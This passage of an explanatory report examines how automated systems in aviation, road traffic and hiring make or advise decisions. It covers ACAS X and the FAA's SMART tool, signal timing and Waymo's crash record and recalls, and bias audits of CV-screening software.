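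| Steps left | Bands apart | Cost of saying nothing | Cost of best advisory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 20 | Advise |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 10 | Advise |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 14 | 21 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | Wait |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Wait |

Waiting makes sense here because the aircraft may drift apart anyway, and there is still time to act if they don't. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same effect in a simplified model of ACAS X, which delays an alert when the aircraft are at nearly the same height and it is unclear which will end up higher. They write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

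The system would alert earlier if the penalty for a collision were 1,000 instead of 100, because waiting with two steps left would then carry a penalty of 50, compared with 30 for climbing. By setting these penalties, engineers therefore decide how many unnecessary alerts pilots should tolerate for a given reduction in risk.

In flight, ACAS X also has to allow for imperfect sensors. Suppose that, with one step left, sensor readings give a 70% chance that our aircraft is in the same band as the other and a 30% chance that it is one band above. For each option, the system averages the costs in the table, weighted by these probabilities. The average is 17 for climbing, 37 for giving no advisory and 44 for descending, so the system advises the pilot to climb. It repeats the calculation every second. If several aircraft are close, it finds the worst outcome of each advisory across all of them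 and picks the advisory whose worst outcome is least bad.

The full problem can involve up to 10 million situations, but in 2012 a desktop computer could produce the table in about 10 minutes. The table took up around 300 megabytes. Engineers can update the logic by loading a new table, without rewriting any code.

### What tests of ACAS X have found

In early simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. Elsewhere they put the safety improvement at 54%, but their risk figures, 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, imply about 46%.

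ACAS X did worse than TCAS in simulations of aircraft approaching parallel runways, issuing 10,363 advisories against 7,580 for TCAS. This happened because the engineers had not included such approaches in the model used to build the table, and dynamic programming finds the best advisory only for the situations the model describes.

In later simulations by Lee and colleagues, a development version of ACAS Xa had a 17% lower probability of near-collision than TCAS 7.1 across about 75 million encounters. The probability was 54% lower in another set of 100,000 encounters, labelled with the code investigators use for Überlingen-type events. In a different set of encounters, ACAS Xa alerted 52% fewer aircraft and reversed its advice 46% less often. The size of the safety gain therefore depends heavily on which encounters the testers choose, but the reduction in alerts is large in both studies.

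Average results can hide rare failures, so Lee and colleagues also searched for them directly. They started 100 simulated encounters from positions likely to lead to trouble and used reinforcement learning to find the most probable pilot manoeuvres that would end in a near-collision. It found near-collisions in 18 of the encounters. Because the search was designed to make ACAS X fail, 18% is not an estimate of its normal failure rate. The search may also have missed possible near-collisions in the other 82 encounters.

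Testers flew 279 scripted encounters in real aircraft and evaluated ACAS Xa in US airspace for nine months. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018. Its standard includes the decision logic as computer code, so outside experts can check it before the equipment is certified. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has adopted ACAS Xa as a standard. Many aircraft will keep TCAS for years, and the two systems coordinate using the same messages.

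Neither system covers every type of aircraft or every phase of flight. In January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues, but it withholds climb and descend advisories close to the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. Developers are working on a version of ACAS X for helicopters. In US general aviation, where many small aircraft have no collision avoidance system, mid-air collisions happen about once every 4 million flight hours, roughly 160 times as often as among jets.

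### What SMART forecasts and proposes

The FAA's new planning software, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is meant to reduce delays before they build up. The agency awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, in June 2026. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* puts its value at nearly $876 million over 12 years. The contract also covers a second system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will supply SMART with data and replace the FAA's ageing software for managing traffic flow.

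SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. It combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, flight paths, weather, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It uses these to predict the demand for each part of the airspace and how many aircraft that part can handle. If demand exceeds capacity, it suggests changes to departure times or routes.

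Suppose 50 flights plan to cross one area between 5 and 6 p.m., and thunderstorms are likely to cut its capacity to 40. If nobody changes the plan, some flights will have to wait on the ground or circle in the air. SMART might suggest that four flights leave 20 minutes later and six go around the storm. The FAA says SMART can plan hours, days or weeks ahead, although storm forecasts become much less reliable after a few days.

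The FAA's SMART software uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Its forecasts can still be wrong. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, promises "the most efficient routes and departure times" but doesn't explain how the software weighs a delay for one flight against a delay for another. That weighting affects which airlines and passengers have to wait. The equivalent choices in ACAS X appear in a published standard.

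Several people review each suggestion before it takes effect. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send recommendations to the agency's national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes the recommendations to local air traffic facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

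### Airline dispatchers and the earlier Flyways software

Air Space Intelligence had already built a similar tool, Flyways AI, for airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. Alaska Airlines began using it in 2021, and Delta and United have since become customers. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how Flyways combines weather, wind and traffic data to suggest more efficient routes, which a dispatcher can accept or ignore. An Alaska manager told Rose that dispatchers were sceptical at first but changed their minds when they saw the results.

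Alaska Airlines says that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures are hard to reconcile. A Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour, so saving even 10,000 hours should save about 8 million gallons. Either the two figures measure different things or at least one is a loose estimate.

Even a reliable result at one airline would be weak evidence of how SMART will perform. An airline dispatcher can choose the best route for a flight and treat other traffic as given, but the FAA has to consider all flights at once. A shortcut for one flight may crowd the airspace that another needs.

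### The dispute over the launch

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and SMART's supplier, Air Space Intelligence, have stressed that people make the decisions. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the company, said, "The machine never makes a decision." Duffy has called SMART "dumb AI". Airline executives have mostly supported it, and they stand to benefit if it reduces their delays and fuel bills.

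The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had played no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not comment on how the software would affect controllers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller, thought the software was useful but doubted that it would solve the larger problem, a shortage of thousands of controllers.

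Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, demanded on launch day that the FAA stop using SMART there. He said the agency should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. He had also heard that controllers received no training on it before the launch, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later eased some of his worries. Beyer still helped lead a letter on 9 October asking the FAA to pause the trial.

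The letter asked for SMART's safety evaluations and the standards the tool would have to meet before the FAA expanded its use. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that the letter also asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they questioned the FAA's decision to start in some of the country's busiest airspace and worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That term, however, usually refers to generative AI.

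SMART gives no instructions to pilots, and controllers still separate the traffic, so it could not steer two aircraft into each other. A more realistic danger is that a bad forecast sends too many flights into one area at once and overloads its controllers. The FAA also wants to use SMART to make room for more flights, which could leave controllers with less slack when something goes wrong. Local managers can reject a suggestion, but this safeguard works only if they have enough time and information to disagree, and the suggestion may rest on traffic and weather hundreds of miles away that they can't easily check.

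### Early results and nationwide expansion

The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its regional centres for high-altitude traffic on 10 November. According to agency figures reported by AVweb, the system had helped reroute 180 flights since its September launch. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, across three major airports. The rerouted flights saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in total.

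These figures don't show that SMART has reduced delays overall. They cover only rerouted flights, and a change that helps one flight may delay another. A better test would compare total delays on similar days with and without SMART, or in similar regions before all of them had it. The nationwide expansion has made the second comparison harder. It would also help to know how many suggestions managers rejected. A very low number could mean either that the advice was good or that managers weren't examining it closely.

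The expansion came before the 90-day evaluation that the lawmakers had asked about would have ended, on about 20 December. According to officials cited by Davis, the FAA carried out phased testing, staff training and assessments before the expansion. AVweb noted that the agency's announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop all departures nationwide for more than four hours. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported more than 10,000 delayed flights and 5,000 cancellations that day. Duffy blamed overloaded switches and routers, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). Air Space Intelligence denied any connection with SMART. AVweb's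 *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA also ruled out a connection, because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the organisations responsible for the software.

On 24 November two dozen House Democrats wrote to the FAA again, asking for the data it had used to validate SMART and for its plans to keep traffic moving if the software failed. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that they also raised claims that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. The lawmakers' deadline was 30 November, but no reply appears to have become public by early December 2026.

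## Road traffic: signal timing and driverless taxis

Cities have used automatic traffic signals since the 1920s to control which stream of vehicles moves next. Driverless taxis steer, brake and pick their own path. The largest US operator, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

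### How Webster's formula sets a fixed cycle

The simplest signals repeat a fixed cycle in which each road gets a green light in turn. An engineer has to choose how long the cycle lasts. According to teaching material from the University of Idaho, a short cycle loses much of each hour to light changes, while a long one makes drivers wait longer for their turn.

In 1958 the British researcher F. V. Webster published a formula for the cycle length that minimises delay. Skill-Lync's *Webster's Signal Timing Formula* gives it as:

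C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

Here C is the cycle length in seconds, and L is the time lost in each cycle while drivers start moving or the last vehicles clear the junction. Y measures how busy the junction is. For each green phase, the engineer divides the flow in the busiest lane by the flow that lane could carry if its light were always green, and Y is the sum of these ratios.

Suppose every lane could carry 1,800 vehicles an hour under a constant green. The busiest lane on the main road has 648 vehicles an hour and the busiest on the side street has 432, so the ratios are 0.36 and 0.24, and their sum, Y, is 0.6. If each cycle loses 10 seconds, the best cycle length is 20 / 0.4, or 50 seconds. The engineer divides the remaining 40 seconds of green time in proportion to the ratios, giving 24 seconds to the main road and 16 to the side street.

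If traffic grew by half, Y would be 0.9 and the formula would give 200 seconds, well above the usual maximum of 90 to 120. As Y approaches 1, the cycle length grows without limit, because the traffic needs nearly the whole hour and leaves almost no time for changing the lights. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* notes that Webster's method was meant for isolated junctions below capacity. It works less well when a junction is nearly full, which is when drivers care most about the timing.

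### Adaptive signals and Surtrac's schedules

A fixed plan suits the traffic that engineers counted when they drew it up, perhaps years ago. Adaptive systems use live measurements. SCOOT, developed in Britain in the 1970s, uses detectors in the road well before the junction to predict queues, then lengthens or shortens each green by a few seconds. It also adjusts the timing between neighbouring junctions so that vehicles released by one light reach the next while it is green. SCATS, developed in Sydney, has detectors at the stop line and gives more time to roads that are using nearly all of their green. Both systems make small, frequent corrections, as an autopilot does.

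Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, plans further ahead. Cameras or radar detect approaching vehicles, and the software groups those travelling close together. It then schedules the groups through the junction in the order that gives the least total delay.

In an invented example, the main road has a green light, and three cars waiting on the side street need 6 seconds to clear. A group of ten cars will arrive on the main road in 10 seconds and need 20 seconds to clear. Each light change takes 5 seconds.

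- If the side street goes first, its three cars wait 5 seconds each. The lights are back to green for the main road after 16 seconds, so the ten cars wait 6 seconds each. The total delay is 75 seconds.
- If the main road goes first, its ten cars don't wait at all, but the three on the side street wait 35 seconds each. The total delay is 105 seconds.

The side street should therefore go first. If the ten cars were only 4 seconds away, the totals would be 135 and 87 seconds, and the main road should go first. With many groups there are too many possible orders to list, so Surtrac uses dynamic programming, the method that also produces the ACAS X table. Surtrac recalculates as often as once a second, changes the signals without a person approving each change, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading towards them.

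The developers tested Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in 2012, comparing it with the existing signal timing on twelve routes through the area. According to the US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements*, average travel time, speed, stops and waiting time all improved by more than 25%. A separate page from the department reports that waiting time fell by 40% and emissions by 20%.

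These are large gains, but they come from one small network, and the people who built the system measured them. They also depend on how good the old timing was, so a city that had just updated its fixed plans would probably gain less.

### Green Light's advice to city engineers

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps, so it needs no new detectors. It models the traffic at a junction and recommends changes to the existing signal plan. City engineers decide whether to adopt them, so Green Light is advisory, unlike Surtrac, which is an acting system. Google (2025) says that engineers can make a change in as little as five minutes. By May 2025 the project covered 18 cities, and in Boston it covered 114 junctions.

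Google Research's *Green Light* reports that early numbers show a potential for up to 30% fewer stops. This is the best case, and the typical result may be much smaller. When the project had 12 test cities, Popular Science pointed out that Google had not published official numbers. Google was still giving the same figure when the project had 18 cities. It is impossible to tell how much Green Light usually helps without the number of stops before and after at each junction, and at similar junctions that Google left alone.

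### Pedestrians, buses and extra traffic

Webster's formula counts delay to vehicles, so a bus carrying 50 people matters no more than a car carrying one. Pedestrians do not appear in the formula, and engineers have to set a minimum green time for them separately. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second needs 20 seconds to cross a 24-metre road, so the 16 seconds of green in the earlier example would be too short. Pedestrians may also have to wait longer to cross if the signals favour large groups of cars. Later versions of Surtrac take account of pedestrians, cyclists and buses, but a city still has to decide how much each person's time should count.

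Shorter delays can also attract more drivers. If better timing brought 10% more traffic to the junction in the example, Y would rise from 0.6 to 0.66 and the best cycle from 50 seconds to 59. The extra traffic would cancel some of the time saved, and total emissions could rise even if each trip became cleaner. The East Liberty test compared drives along the same routes under two kinds of control, so it couldn't measure this effect.

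### How a driverless taxi perceives and plans

A signal controller chooses among a few phases, but a driverless taxi has to deal with anything it meets on the road. The usual design divides the work into three parts:

1. Perception finds out what is around the car. Waymo's vehicles use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software combines these readings with a detailed map and tracks the position and speed of each nearby object.
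2. Prediction estimates what each road user might do next. A cyclist approaching a parked van might have an 80% chance of moving out around it and a 20% chance of stopping.
3. Planning compares possible paths for the car, weighing the risk of a collision, the traffic rules, comfort and progress. The car follows the best one for a fraction of a second, and then the software repeats the whole process.

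When the car encounters something unusual, it can contact a remote worker for help. The worker might indicate which lane is open around a fallen tree, for example, while the car continues to do the driving. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice.

SAE classes these taxis as Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Airliners delegate much less to automation, since two pilots can take over.

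Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo once relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green, but gradually replaced them with fewer, larger models. Its current design combines a fast model that processes sensor readings with a slower one, based on Google's Gemini, that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Gemini is a general-purpose model, but Waymo has trained this version on driving.

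Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says it tried this approach and was not satisfied with its safety. It still runs a separate check on the path its models propose. Engineers can test this check on its own and see whether an error came from missing an object or from planning badly around it. An end-to-end network may avoid mistakes caused when one part passes incomplete information to the next, but it is harder to inspect.

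### Adding cities and freeways in stages

Waymo launched its public service in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The service now covers 15 metropolitan areas. For each new place, Waymo runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

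The number of vehicles still varies greatly from city to city. Bloomberg estimated that in September 2026 there were more than 1,200 around San Francisco but only dozens in Denver (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo's whole fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in October. The company reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

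Expanding in stages limits the number of people exposed to an unknown problem and lets engineers fix it before the next step. But some steps are large. Waymo's published safety comparison covers five areas, none of which gets much snow, but in September 2026 the company began service in Denver, which does. Another large step was opening freeways to passengers in November 2025, and freeways have caused Waymo the most trouble with regulators.

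### Comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers

Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. To judge their safety, researchers need the number of crashes, the distance driven, and a human crash rate for similar roads.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from all operators of driverless vehicles. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most.

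On this basis, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have made the count unusually low. But even if the true figure were 9, near the top of the 95% confidence interval, the reduction would still be about 85%.

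The human rate for injury crashes includes an upward correction for the estimated 32% that people do not report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, driverless operators had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

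The two studies agree less well about individual cities:

| City | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

The studies cover different periods and count different crashes, and IIHS had little data from Austin. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistency in which crashes people report to the police. The overall direction is clear, but the percentage for any one city depends heavily on the method.

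Insurance claims avoid some of these reporting problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, and puts the reduction in claims at 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury.

### Criticisms of the comparison

One criticism is that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark, since it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that these people are on the road now, so comparing with the average shows what its taxis would change. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so a separate rate for them is hard to calculate. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers in the newest cars, which partly answers the criticism, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

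A report from the group Impact NYC held Waymo to a higher bar by comparing it with New York's existing for-hire vehicles. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, says the finding is wrong. Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark, but the report compares New York drivers with a fleet that has driven mostly in other cities. Location matters because crash rates vary widely between cities. In Waymo's own data, human drivers' rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

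Empty vehicles also make the comparison harder, because they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes from several driverless operators that were severe enough to compare with human ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

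Jang's result concerns how severe a crash is once it happens, so it does not mean that 42% of the reduction in Waymo's crash rate is false. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its vehicle. It also says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. This is a good reply, although the true reduction in injuries is probably somewhat smaller for trips with passengers.

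Jang also found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the rear vehicle only about 12% as often as the front one, while human drivers were in each position equally often. Jang found no sign in the data that driverless cars lowered this ratio by braking more abruptly than people expect and so being hit more often.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with an average record would have had only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, an early post by Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week, a tenth of today's number. Koopman more recently told The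 New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that it would take a billion miles. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace would reach a billion in early 2030.

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies instead on serious injuries, which are more common and so can be compared over fewer miles. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but the data come from city streets, and a rare failure at freeway speed could be far deadlier.

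Nobody can make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Crash reports also leave out other kinds of harm. The Verge Today describes a Waymo vehicle that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

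### Recalls and the freeway ban

Since late 2025, Waymo has repeatedly recalled its vehicles for failures in unusual situations, usually by sending a software update to the whole fleet. The first of these recalls, in December 2025, covered about 3,000 vehicles after some had passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

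In May 2026, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets. The same month it stopped freeway rides in four areas because vehicles had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the filing, which said the software might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A car might detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid a hazard its software rated as worse.

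Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its vehicles entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other state.

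Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Its crash rates therefore exclude such events, even though road workers could have been in the vehicles' path. The 95% reduction in serious crashes also doesn't address the DMV's concern, because the comparison leaves out freeways.

The company filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, which its vehicles had entered in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The other followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. A taxi stopped when an officer signalled, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of him. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and hit another car. A human driver would normally remember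 the officer's signal and keep waiting.

Waymo finished updating its software for hand signals in early November but was still working on the freeway problem when it filed the recalls. The DMV will keep the ban until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban applies only to freeways, so Waymo's taxis can still use ordinary streets in California.

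## Hiring: scoring and screening job applicants

Mistakes in hiring software are easier to miss than a driverless taxi entering a closed road, because the employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and the applicant gets a short email or no reply. There is also no simple measurement to check the software against, as there is when an autopilot compares its altitude with the one the pilot selected. Managers in the same company may disagree about who was a good hire.

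More than 80% of US employers and nearly all Fortune 500 companies use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited by CNA. HireVue, which sells interview software, puts the figure at seven in ten companies, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Such surveys can count anything from a chatbot that books interviews to a model that ranks candidates, so they don't measure how many applicants software has judged.

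### One application, from upload to rejection

Suppose a 52-year-old bookkeeper applies for a payroll job along with 399 other people. She recently returned to work after 18 months of medical treatment. The numbers are invented, and screening products differ in which steps they include.

1. The software parses her CV, which means sorting the text into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. If the layout is unusual, it may attach a date to the wrong job.
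2. The application form asks knock-out questions, such as whether she may legally work in the country. The employer sets the acceptable answers, and a wrong one brings immediate rejection. She passes.
3. The software matches her skills to the job description. The posting lists four skills and her CV lists four, and three of them are the same. A common measure called cosine similarity divides the number of shared skills by the square root of 4 × 4, which gives 0.75.
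4. It then calculates a score. The employer allows 60 points for skills, 25 for experience and 15 for steady recent work. She gets 45, 25 and 6, a total of 76. Without the gap in her employment she would have scored 85.
5. It ranks all 400 applicants. Her 76 points put her 63rd, while 85 would have put her 21st.
6. A recruiter reads from the top, has enough people to interview after 40 applications, and rejects the other 360 with one click.

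The cut-off of 40, which nobody chose, depended on how much time the recruiter had and how many good candidates were near the top. The software is advisory for the 40 applications the recruiter reads, but its ranking is in effect the decision for the other 360.

Newer systems use a language model to turn the whole CV and job description into lists of numbers, then measure how similar the lists are. This helps applicants who describe the right skills in different words. It also means anything in the text, including a name or a hobby, can change the result.

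### How bias survives when the software can't see age or sex

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known early failure. Jeffrey Dastin described it for Reuters in 2018 in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Engineers started the project in 2014 and trained its models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges.

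The engineers corrected for these terms but could not rule out that the models would find others. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

A proxy is information that stands in for a protected trait. A graduation year suggests age, and a postcode can suggest race. Employment gaps are a proxy for illness, and also for sex, because women more often take time off to care for children. Suppose 30% of women and 10% of men in a group of applicants have a gap, and the software has no information about anyone's sex. If it passes 60% of people without a gap and 20% of people with one, it still passes only 48% of women, compared with 56% of men.

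Employers can rarely delete every proxy for a protected trait. They can easily drop graduation year, but years of experience also reveal age and may matter for the job. Removing the protected traits themselves from the data can make bias harder to find, because testers need to know which applicants are women or over 40 to compare results.

A model trained to predict whom the company used to hire will tend to repeat the recruiters' preferences, good and bad. Predicting job performance would be closer to what the employer wants, but the company, like the bank in the loan example, has records only for people it accepted.

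In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used application records from a large US company to compare two screening models. The first was a standard model, which favours applicants resembling past successes, and the second gives extra credit to applicants about whom it has little data. Both models picked candidates who were more likely to be hired after an interview than those the company's recruiters picked. The standard model chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the second model increased diversity. The researchers estimated these effects from past records and did not run the models on live applications.

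### The four-fifths test

In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting discriminatory selection. It is a warning sign if a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate.

If 100 of 200 applicants in one group pass and 60 of 200 in another, the pass rates are 50% and 30%. The ratio is 0.6, so the employer fails the test. An employer that fails has not necessarily broken the law, because it can still try to show that the requirement is necessary for the job, and an employer that passes may still have broken it. The software in the example with employment gaps would pass, because its ratio is 48 / 56, or about 0.86.

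The test doesn't account for sample size. If 5 of 10 people pass in one group and 3 of 10 in the other, the ratio is again 0.6, but chance could easily explain the difference. With the same pass rates and 200 people in each group, the gap is about four standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. In very large groups, the ratio can be close to 1 even when chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. If a million people apply from each group and the pass rates are 50% and 49%, the ratio is 0.98, but the gap is about 14 standard deviations.

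The four-fifths rule can also hide differences when employers apply it to broad groups or single steps. Suppose 60% of Black men and White women pass a screen, but only 40% of Black women and White men do. If the four groups are the same size, the pass rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants. The gap appears only when race and sex are considered together. Differences can also build up across steps. Three screening steps with a ratio of 0.85 would each pass on their own, but together their ratio is about 0.61, below the 0.8 threshold.

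Finally, the test leaves out whether the software picks good workers. An employer could pass perfectly by drawing names from a hat.

### Audits of language models that rank CVs

Researchers often test for bias by changing only the name on a CV. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They put 120 names on more than 500 CVs and had three language models measure how well each matched real job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test.

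These percentages show how often the researchers found a bias, but not how large it was. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues measured the size of the bias by having five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and Black men got lower ones. An and colleagues estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

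The two studies' results for women conflict, perhaps because they used the models differently. Wilson and Caliskan measured how closely a CV matched a job description, whereas An and colleagues asked chatbots for a score. An employer therefore can't assume that a model found fair in one product will be fair in another. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced.

Human screening has similar problems. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. That gap is within the range An and colleagues estimated for language models, although some of those employers may have used screening software too. Unlike a biased recruiter, who affects the jobs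 at one company, a biased model can lower the same person's ranking at hundreds of companies.

Software can also improve on the decisions it learned from. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Bo Cowgill describes a field experiment that tested a CV-screening model in white-collar hiring. Candidates selected with the model were 14% more likely to pass interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. The gains came largely from unconventional candidates, such as those without referrals or degrees from elite colleges.

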